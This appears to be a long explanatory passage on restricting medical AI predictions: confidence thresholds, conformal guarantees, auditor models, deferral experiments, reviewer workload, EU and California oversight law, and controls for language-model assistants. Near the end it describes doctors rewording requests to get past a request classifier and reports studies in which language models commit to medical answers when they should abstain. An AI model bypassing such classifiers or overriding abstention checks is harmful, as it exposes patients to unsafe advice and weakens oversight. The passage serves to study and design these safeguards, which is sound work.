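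The same change did not work on photographs of everyday objects in six kinds of setting. It raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it was no better than adding random noise to the original confidence scores. Random noise makes coverage more equal because it withholds good and bad predictions alike, so a hospital should not treat equal coverage as a goal in itself. Withholding more predictions for a group makes sense when the model is worse for that group, if the withheld predictions are the bad ones and those patients get a proper review.

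### Separate thresholds

The most direct response to unequal results is to give each group its own threshold. The hospital chooses a maximum error rate, say 5%, and finds the lowest threshold that keeps each group's error rate within that limit. If the model is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers for a group, a stricter threshold won't help, and the hospital should withhold all predictions for that group.

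Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, add a margin for chance. For each possible threshold, they count the errors among the kept predictions in a set of labelled cases and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. They accept a threshold only if this limit, not just the measured rate, is below the maximum allowed. When they test several groups, they divide the permitted chance of a mistake among them, as in the Bonferroni correction.

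This takes a minimum number of cases even if the model makes no errors at all:

| Maximum error rate | Error-free cases needed for one group, at 95% confidence | Error-free cases needed in each of five groups, at 95% confidence for all five together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Showing that the error rate in one group is within a 5% limit takes 59 cases if the model makes no errors and 93 if it makes one. Only cases whose predictions the threshold would keep count towards these totals. If the limit is on missed disease, the cases must also be patients who have the disease, and the hypothetical hospital sees about 133 such patients a year among its men with a high BMI.

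Salem and colleagues tested their method on language models answering multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, a moderate change in the mix of questions pushed the error rate past its limit in up to 47% of trials. With their method, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one set of questions, but the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On a harder set, one of these two models didn't answer any questions.

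When a case fails its own group's threshold, the method can also test it against the threshold of a broader group. It calibrates the broader threshold on such cases from several groups combined, so the error limit applies to the combined cases, not to each group separately. A hospital that wants the limit to hold in a known failure region should switch this fallback off there.

Separate thresholds normally require the software to know each patient's group. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a separate predictor for each group and a further program that sets how much weight to give each predictor and the clinician's opinion. This program uses only the image, so the system needs group labels only in training. They report better trade-offs between accuracy, equality and clinicians' workload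 than with methods that address fairness or cooperation separately. However, a hospital would need a new model, not just a new threshold.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to produce a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the heart model, the hospital could take films with known diagnoses and record the probability the model gives the correct diagnosis for each one. Suppose this probability is at least 20% for 90% of the films. For a new film, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 95% to a normal heart and 5% to an enlarged one, the list contains only "normal". If it gives 70% and 30%, the list contains both, and the software withholds the prediction because the list does not favour either.

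The lists will contain the right diagnosis for about 90% of new patients if these patients resemble the ones used for calibration. Researchers use "coverage" for both this share and the share of predictions the hospital keeps, but the two are different measures.

The 90% is an average over everyone, so a failure region can still do much worse. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee it for each individual patient without strong additional assumptions. As a compromise, the hospital can calibrate each group separately, which researchers call group-wise or Mondrian conformal prediction. The guarantee is then:

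P(the list contains the right diagnosis | group g) ≥ 90%

This is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows how much the true share can differ from the target when the set is small. With 40 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true share could plausibly be from 80% to 97%. With 400 cases, the range is 87% to 93%.

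Calibrating each group separately can be counterproductive when groups are small. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted Americans' attitudes to AI and divided people into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases each. For their best model, the average gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 13.5 percentage points with one common threshold and 14.7 with separate thresholds. They then tried a weighted average of the two, giving a group's own threshold a weight of n ÷ (n + 50), where *n* is its number of cases. That weight was 39% for a group of 32 and 88% for a group of 355. The gap was then 13.3 points, about the same as with the common threshold, but the weighted method has no formal guarantee.

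Even when the guarantee holds overall, the error rate can be higher for some films. A list with both diagnoses always contains the right one, so all the errors are in lists with a single diagnosis. If half of the films get both diagnoses and 10% of all lists are wrong, then 20% of the single diagnoses, the only predictions radiologists see, are wrong. A program that always answered "normal" for the men with a high BMI would be right for 92% of them and meet the 90% target, but it would miss every enlarged heart. To prevent this, the hospital has to calibrate films with and without the disease separately, which again requires many films of enlarged hearts.

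*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) recommends reporting the result for the worst-served diagnosis along with the size of the lists and the share of cases the model defers. The best setting depends on how the hospital weighs errors, ambiguous lists and reviews, and on how many reviews its staff can do.

### From confidence zones to auditor models

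Unlike the methods above, which estimate whether the model is wrong, a 2023 laboratory experiment estimated when the model would mislead its users. Brown and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their work. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked scans of 200 knees for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

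The researchers compared each clinician's two answers for the same knee and found that the AI corrected 833 errors and turned 132 correct answers into errors. They calculated that the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them when its estimated probability of a tear was between about 10% and 88%. Only 16 of the 200 scans were in this range. The researchers had warned the clinicians about low-confidence predictions beforehand and displayed the confidence on screen, but clinicians still followed wrong ones.

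To estimate the effect of hiding the AI's answers for those 16 scans, the researchers substituted the answers the clinicians had given without the AI. Misleading events fell from 132 to 77, a 41.7% cut in automation bias, while corrections fell only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes fell by just 8.6%, from 290 to 265 out of 8,000 readings. Even this reduction may be optimistic, because the researchers used the same readings to choose the zone and to measure its benefit, and no clinician read the scans with some answers hidden.

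A zone like this depends mainly on the model's output, so it can miss a group in which the model is confidently wrong. An auditor model can also use other information. Brown and colleagues compared three auditors on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, the main model predicted whether an emergency patient would die or enter intensive care within 24 hours, using about 60,000 records from Vanderbilt and 394,000 from Boston. At discharge, it predicted whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days, using about 59,000 records from Vanderbilt and 363,000 from Boston.

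The first auditor used logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict the main model's errors. Its inputs were the model's estimate, the model's uncertainty and the clinician's own judgement. The second predicted errors with decision trees, which can pick out groups of patients. The third used the same kind of trees to predict whether the main model's uncertainty would be high. The researchers had split uncertainty into "high" and "low" groups of roughly equal size, so a perfectly accurate auditor would withhold about half of the predictions.

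### Simulated clinicians

Brown and colleagues simulated the clinicians' responses to the model. They took each clinician's original decision from the records and used two rules to determine whether a prediction would have changed it. The simulated clinician always accepted the model's advice for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. In both cases, the clinician changed the decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome. At triage, the clinician gave the patient a more urgent rating, and at discharge, the clinician admitted the patient instead of sending them home.

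The researchers trained the models on three quarters of the records, tested them on the rest, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times. The average AUROCs were:

| | Triage, Vanderbilt | Triage, Boston | Discharge, Vanderbilt | Discharge, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| Clinicians alone | 0.772 | 0.804 | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| Clinicians with every prediction | 0.796 | 0.837 | 0.814 | 0.821 |
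| With auditor 1 (formula, errors) | 0.784 | 0.811 | 0.905 | 0.885 |
| With auditor 2 (trees, errors) | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| With auditor 3 (trees, uncertainty) | 0.773 | 0.807 | 0.914 | 0.916 |

At triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, withholding some of its predictions gave better results than clinicians alone but worse results than showing every prediction. The clinicians were better than the model at discharge, and showing them every prediction made their decisions much worse. The auditors prevented most or all of this damage. But the best of them beat the unaided clinicians by only 0.009 at Vanderbilt and did 0.010 worse than them in Boston, so either hospital could have achieved nearly the same result by switching the model off at discharge.

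An auditor can also withhold too much. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. For triage at Vanderbilt, showing all its predictions raised the clinicians' AUROC from 0.772 to 0.941. With the second auditor, the AUROC was 0.772, the same as without the model. These results support comparing clinicians with and without the model before adding an auditor, as in the decision procedure above, because the comparison may show that the hospital should display all the predictions or none.

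### Fairness of the auditors

Brown and colleagues also compared white patients with all others, people under 50 with older people, and men with everyone else. For each pair they averaged two differences:

Unfairness = ½ × |difference in sensitivity| + ½ × |difference in false alarm rate|

In the combined results for the three pairs, at least one auditor improved on the clinicians' performance when the model was better than they were, and did so without making their decisions less fair. When the clinicians were better, their decisions were either fairer than those made with at least one of the auditors or not significantly different in fairness. With the realistic model, withholding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. The auditor that predicted uncertainty gave the fairest results of the three auditors in four of eight tests.

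This is limited evidence against the fear that auditors will mainly harm disadvantaged patients. The groups were so broad that a small failure region could have gone unnoticed. The measure also compares final decisions and does not show whether some groups lost more predictions than others. A hospital should therefore calculate coverage and selective risk, with the auditor running, for each entry on its list.

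The performance results similarly depend on the simulation. They changed little when Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate, but the researchers did not test leaving out one of the rules, and real clinicians may react to a missing prediction in ways the rules don't cover. The records are also an imperfect standard, because if a patient got an urgent rating, received fast treatment and recovered, the rating counts as a false alarm.

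The auditors were trained on the main model's predictions for its own training records, and a model usually makes fewer errors on those than on new patients. A hospital building an auditor should train it on cases the main model has never seen, and keep a separate set to test whether the withheld predictions are worse than the rest. Brown and colleagues warn that an auditor can become outdated as patients or clinical practice change. It may then miss new kinds of error while staff assume that any prediction they see has passed a reliable check.

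## Requiring a person to decide

Clinicians may act on a notice that a prediction has been withheld, because the notice is itself information. Simulations of withheld predictions, such as the one by Brown and colleagues, leave out this possible effect by assuming that the clinician decides exactly as if the hospital had no model.

### Clinicians told that the model defers

Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. The clinicians had to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Each cause has its own standard treatment, and a patient can have any combination of the three, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for each patient.

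The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients, each with a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to settle the diagnoses. A model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each condition, which gave 135 scores. The researchers picked out 28 of these, nearly all of which were wrong.

Every clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it, three of whom had at least one of these bad scores. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the bad ones, and they first had to confirm that a deferral gave no hint about whether the patient had the condition. For the conditions with bad scores, the results were:

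| | No model | Bad scores shown | Bad scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad scores prevented almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Of every 100 treatments patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more after a deferral than with no model. The researchers point out that for this illness, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one.

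The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference between 55% and 62% accuracy was not. The researchers compared each group only with the unaided decisions, so they did not test whether the improvement from 50% to 55% was significant. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 40% to 69% for the 55% figure.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. Or the scores they could still see may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The second explanation would matter less for the invented hospital, whose model looks for only one condition. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, so a belief that the cases were easy probably does not explain the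 missed treatments.

### Experience and other limits of the experiment

Jabbour and colleagues also split the missed treatments by type of clinician:

| | Clinicians | No model | Bad scores shown | Bad scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used decision-support software at work | 78 | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Had not used it | 181 | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Physicians | 191 | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66 | 31% | 43% | 41% |

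Clinicians who had used such software before missed hardly any more treatments after a deferral. Practice might therefore solve the problem, but the study was too small to test differences between groups. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be men and physicians, so something other than experience may explain the result. Longer medical training did not seem to help, since missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among the others.

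The clinicians answered an online survey, with no patient at risk. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. A real hospital does not have these, so it would show some bad scores and withhold more good ones.

Another weakness is that the three patients without the model always came first. Missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups, possibly in part because participants were tired or rushing by then. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the model.

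If a deferral notice had the same effect on the invented hospital's radiologists, they would miss about 53 of the 133 enlarged hearts a year among men with a high BMI. By the earlier estimates, they would miss about 39 with no model and at least 73 if they saw its output. Withholding the output would still prevent misses, but the notice would cancel part of the benefit.

### An experiment in which deferral helped

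An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. This can be difficult because the animal may be far away, camouflaged or only partly in the frame.

Each person saw 80 photographs about which a model had been too uncertain to decide. For some, the screen said that the model had deferred. For others, it showed the model's prediction, both pieces of information or neither. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. People's accuracy was as follows, with the figures in the right-hand column worked out from the published averages:

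| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice improved people's accuracy and the prediction reduced it. Bondi and colleagues think the notice may have led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took. Seeing the model's prediction without the notice lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the model was wrong. It raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points when the model was right, because people gave the same answer as the model on most of those photographs even without seeing its prediction.

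The two experiments differ in many ways, including their participants, stakes and number of questions per case. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their result to hold for every task or level of expertise. In both experiments, showing people wrong predictions made their decisions worse. Deferral notices helped in one experiment and may have caused missed treatments in the other, so neither supports the assumption that people ignore them.

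One problem with handing difficult cases to people is that people and models can find the same cases hard. When participants judged the photographs without seeing the model's prediction, they correctly judged 66% of those the model got right but only 51% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Before a hospital relies on a human decision in a failure region, it should measure its reviewers' accuracy on those cases, because their average accuracy on all cases may be much higher.

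### German breast screening

PRAIM is a study of AI used in real care, in Germany's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists in the programme independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall her for more tests. The study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

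The AI system, made by the German company Vara, gave advice only when its confidence was high. It tagged about 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal" before the radiologist opened them. For another 1.5%, it prepared an alert that marked a suspicious area. It gave no advice on the remaining examinations, about 39%.

The software showed the alert only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. It appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

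| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more (5.7% to 30.8% more) |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |

These results are promising for a system that withholds uncertain predictions, but they can't show whether withholding them helped, because no comparison group of radiologists saw those predictions. The alerts alone might account for most of the additional cancers detected. The study also does not separately report how radiologists did on the examinations without advice, which are the most like deferred cases.

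Another weakness of the comparison is that radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it mainly for examinations tagged as normal and read the others in their usual software, which left more cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. The corrected result held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

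Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never cause harm. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not yet know how many cancers both groups had missed, or how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

### Wording and display of a deferral

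A hospital could try to avoid the effects of a deferral notice by hiding the score without comment. This is risky if the screen normally shows only warnings, because a hidden score would look like a negative result. Even where every film normally has a score, staff will notice the missing ones and guess what they mean.

A missing label can reveal a lot. In the German AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal and 1,659 among the other 105,848. Women whose examinations lacked the tag were therefore more than 100 times as likely to be diagnosed with cancer.

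A deferral can also reveal the prediction it is meant to hide. The heart model mostly fails by missing disease, so the hospital might withhold only its negative results for men with a high BMI. But radiologists would soon learn that every notice meant the model had classified the heart as normal. To prevent this, the hospital has to withhold the positive results for these men too.

"The model defers to you" doesn't explain why. A more informative notice for the men's films would be: "No AI result. The model misses most enlarged hearts in this group. Please assess the heart size yourself." This tells the radiologist which mistake to worry about and makes it harder to take the missing result as good news. If nobody has tested the model on a group, the notice should say that instead. No evidence supports either wording, and a warning about missed disease might lead to too many positive diagnoses.

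It may also help to make the radiologist answer a specific question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, before the software accepts the report, but this is unlikely to be enough by itself. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to rate the likelihood of every condition, including those on which the model deferred, and still missed more treatments.

If a model covers several conditions, the hospital could hide all its scores until the clinician has recorded an opinion on each condition. Scores for some conditions then could not distract the clinician from the conditions whose scores are withheld. But the clinician would also have to form these opinions without the reliable scores.

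A hospital can compare two wordings of a notice by having radiologists read archived films with known diagnoses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed disease from 31% to 42%, it needs about 300 readings of diseased films for each wording, and more if the same few radiologists do all the readings. The test should also include films with no notice, since both wordings might make radiologists less accurate.

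### What the rule has to specify

A rule that "a clinician must review these cases" leaves almost everything open. It does not say which clinician, what they should look at or what happens if they are busy. For the men's films, a more useful rule might be:

1. The software sends the film to the senior chest radiologist on duty, whose name is on the rota.
2. It hides the model's score and shows the patient's earlier films and the reason for the X-ray.
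3. The radiologist records whether the heart is enlarged, and the software saves this answer permanently.
4. The software shows the score afterwards only if the hospital has evidence that this helps. If the radiologist then changes the answer, the software keeps both versions and the reason for the change.
5. If nobody has answered within four hours, or 30 minutes for an urgent film, the software alerts a second named radiologist. It never sends out a report based on the model alone.

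Naming the role responsible for the decision matters because two radiologists can otherwise each assume that the other has dealt with a film. The person in that role needs the skill to judge these particular cases and the authority to act on their judgement. A radiologist should be able to order a heart scan or hold back a report without asking a manager. Busy staff have a reason to agree with the model if disagreeing takes a form and a phone call instead of one click.

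In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) warn against using AI in ways that make clinicians liable without giving them meaningful control. They note that clinicians are accountable whether they follow or override an AI recommendation, and usually can't see how the model reached it. If a hospital requires clinicians to sign off without giving them the means to make a real decision, the requirement mainly shifts blame.

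The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the model. Earlier films may show whether the heart has grown, and the patient's symptoms may justify a scan even when the film is unclear. A reviewer who has only the film the model used may make the same mistake, as people did with the Serengeti photographs.

If reviewers record an opinion before seeing the model's output, the model can't influence that first opinion. The German alerts show that software can enforce this order in routine care. But a radiologist who expects an alert to catch any mistake may look less closely the first time. The hospital can check for this by comparing the stored first opinions with the final diagnoses. It can also use them to measure how often reviewers disagree with the model.

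For the most dangerous failures, the hospital can require two people to decide. This is much less useful if the second person sees the first person's answer, because a colleague's answer can sway people as easily as a machine's.

The fallback in step 5 matters most at night. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a nurse who gets a sepsis alert at two in the morning for a patient who seems well, after the same software has raised several alerts that shift. The clinician has seconds to decide whether to trust the alert. The hospital should decide in advance who takes over in such situations and whether the case can safely wait until morning.

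### The reviewers' time

Suppose the hospital adopts a strict confidence threshold and defers 200 of its 1,000 weekly films to a radiologist who spends 25 hours a week reading films. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours, or four-fifths of the radiologist's reading time.

How much of this work is new depends on how long radiologists already spend on these films. If they read every film and usually spend three minutes on each, the deferrals add ten hours. If the model had been clearing these patients without a doctor, the deferrals add the full 20 hours. Requiring two radiologists to decide each case would bring the total to 40 hours.

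Deferred films tend to be harder, so a plan based on the hospital's average reading time for all films would allow too little time for them. The hospital should time some deferred films instead. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

Providing exactly 20 hours of staff time is not enough either, because films do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random while a reviewer is on duty, and reading times vary widely around six minutes, a standard formula gives the average wait:

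Average wait = 6 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the films take up.

| Reviewer hours a week | Share of time in use | Average wait before reading starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 12 minutes |
| 25 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 21 | 95% | 2 hours |

With 20 hours or fewer a week, the queue keeps growing. If the hospital can provide only 15 hours, its radiologists can review 150 films properly and leave 50 unread, and after four weeks 200 patients will be waiting. Or they can read all 200 films each week by spending four and a half minutes on each. The records would still contain a human decision for every patient, but the hospital would not know whether the shorter reading was good enough.

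It is better to reduce the number of deferrals openly. The hospital can estimate how many missed diagnoses each restriction prevents per hour of review and keep the restrictions that prevent the most. Reviewing the 32 men's films takes just over three hours a week, or about 166 hours a year. By the earlier estimates, radiologists who did not see the model's output would find at least 34 more enlarged hearts a year among these men, so the hospital would spend at most about five hours of review on each additional one found. If a deferral notice made radiologists miss more disease, as in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the figure would be about eight hours.

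Lowering the confidence threshold also saves time, but the system then shows some of the bad predictions it used to withhold. If the hospital can't carry out the reviews that make a model safe, that is a reason not to use the model for those patients.

### Legal duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight of a high-risk system between its supplier and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

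The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the user, such as a hospital, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements fit most of the rule for the men's films, although the article does not specify how much time or staff counts as "support".

Neither duty applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives these dates:

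| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's heart model would normally be a medical device, so the later date would apply. Older guidance may give the wrong date. For example, *The EU AI Act*, a health care compliance guide published in June by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), gives August 2026 as the date hospitals should prepare for. The EU changed the dates the following month, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

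Many models already in use may never come under these duties. According to Legal 500, a system placed on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching the duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and cite an EU survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

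These articles do not generally require a person to decide each case. The main exception is biometric identification, which two people must confirm. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 14 even if its radiologists see every bad prediction, as long as they understand the model's limits and can override it. The duty to remain aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since the earlier experiments suggest that knowing about AI's weaknesses does not stop people from following wrong advice.

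California has a stricter rule for health insurers. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, they may not let AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. This person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

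The law specifies who decides and what information they must consider. It applies to the decisions most likely to harm patients, since insurers may still approve care automatically. But it sets no minimum time for a review and does not prevent the physician from seeing the software's recommendation first. In 2023, before the law passed, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A physician who works at that speed is formally the decision-maker but cannot have considered a patient's history.

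### The objection that oversight legitimises bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials and suppliers can point to the human overseer as a safeguard. They can also blame that person when something goes wrong.

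An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and think they can stop worrying once a human is checking the AI.

Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. If the agency could not show that people could oversee the algorithm, it could not cite oversight as a reason to adopt it.

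His argument applies to a hospital that knows its model misses most enlarged hearts in one group of patients and responds by asking radiologists to be careful. The hospital keeps using the model, and the radiologists become responsible for errors that the model has made harder for them to notice.

People's ability to correct a model depends on the task and on how the work is arranged. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

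This only indirectly supports requiring a human decision in a failure region where clinicians are better than the model, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared whole tasks, not the difficult cases within one task. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Those three had better results on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference, so a hospital should not count on these to make a review effective.

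Making a required decision is also easier than providing the oversight Green criticises. The hospital has already identified the risky films, so the radiologist does not have to watch a model all day to catch its rare mistakes. The radiologist reads each of those films without seeing the model's score, as in ordinary radiology.

Green sensibly demands evidence in advance, and this arrangement meets that demand only if the hospital has tested it. The hospital should show that its reviewers find more disease in these films without the model's output on the screen than with it, at the speed and staffing they will have in practice. It should also put a senior manager in charge of the restriction, so that the radiologist who signs the report is not the only person answerable for a failure the hospital already knew about.

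## Restricting systems that accept open-ended requests

A hospital can send the men's films to a radiologist because software recognises them from two fields in the record. With a language model, which replies in writing to whatever a user types, software has much less information for recognising restricted cases. Suppose the invented hospital also offers its doctors an assistant built on such a model, and tests show that it often recommends dangerously high doses for patients with kidney failure. The hospital can easily add this to its list of failures, but enforcing a restriction is harder.

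Doctors can ask about such a patient in many ways. One might mention dialysis, while another gives only a blood result that implies kidney failure, so no list of words will catch every case. Tests are also less conclusive. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative AI, which produces new text or images, can respond differently to similar inputs, so a safe answer to one wording is weak evidence that the answer to another will be safe.

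Users may also give relevant facts over several messages. The doctor may ask for a standard dose, get a correct answer and only then add that the patient is on dialysis. Software that checks only the first message will treat the whole conversation as eligible. The software should check the full conversation after every message. If the patient turns out to be outside the scope, it should mark the earlier answer as unsafe to use.

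An assistant may draft letters, summarise records and suggest diagnoses, and do some of these tasks much better than others. Each entry on the list must therefore name a task as well as a group of patients. With 20 tasks and 50 groups, there are 1,000 combinations. Showing that the error rate is no more than 5% takes at least 59 cases per combination, or 59,000 in all, so most combinations will probably stay on the list as untested.

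### Controls and their weaknesses

The hospital cannot list every bad request, but it can list the permitted tasks and refuse everything else, including requests nobody foresaw. This works best if users choose a task from a menu, because a typed request can mix tasks. For example, "Summarise her medicines and flag anything that needs changing" combines a permitted summary with dosing advice.

If users type freely, the hospital needs a request classifier, a second model that labels each request as permitted or not. Suppose doctors send 10,000 requests a week, including 200 about doses in kidney failure, which are not permitted. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the others would let 10 prohibited requests through and stop 386 requests, 196 of them harmless. Doctors who often get mistaken refusals will learn to reword their requests. If every wording had an independent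 5% chance of getting through, a doctor who tried three would succeed 14% of the time.

The hospital can also require certain facts before the assistant answers. For a dosing question, the software could take the patient's age, weight, kidney function and current medicines from the record, or ask for them. This turns part of the conversation into a form, so the software can run an ordinary eligibility check. The check still has the same weaknesses, including outdated or invented values, and it covers only the facts that someone thought to require.

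Some language models, known as agents, can also act through other software, for example by ordering tests or sending prescriptions. The hospital can let an agent draft prescriptions without giving it permission to send them. This is the most dependable of the controls, because the prescribing software enforces it without interpreting any text. But it doesn't stop a person from following bad advice, and a doctor who signs 50 drafts in a row may not read them all.

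Finally, the assistant can escalate a case to a person. It can do this when the case meets a fixed condition, such as a dose above a set limit, or when the user asks. Developers often also rely on the model to detect when a case is too complicated or when it lacks information, which works only if the model detects these cases well.

### Do medical language models abstain when they should?

Recent evidence suggests that language models often don't abstain when they should. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, describe two other studies from 2026. Cocchieri and colleagues found that language models often commit to an answer on medical questions even when given an explicit option to abstain. Machcha and colleagues found that models that diagnose well do not necessarily abstain appropriately. Tang and Chen, citing the same two studies, describe abstention as nearly unrelated to accuracy.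 A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model with excellent examination results will abstain when it should, and has to test this separately.

In their own experiment, Yang and Wu gave models three options: decide on a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. The last two are separate because a model may lack a fact that somebody could easily find out, or the case may need a clinician.

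They took 50 computer-generated patients from a public collection called DDXPlus and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the information about each one, which made 200 test cases. The models were not told how much was missing. A model that asked could choose one question from a list of those still unanswered. It received the answer from the patient's record and then had to decide or defer. The models' first choices were very different:

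| | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models disagreed in 137 of the 200 cases. If a hospital replaced Gemini with GPT and kept the same instructions, deferrals could rise from 3 to 51 in every 200 cases, and its reviewers' work could increase to match. The researchers ran GPT with its reasoning turned off and did not fix this setting for the other models, so some of the difference may come from the settings.

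Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it had already seen everything. The researchers also gave Qwen the same 200 cases with only two options, to decide or to abstain:

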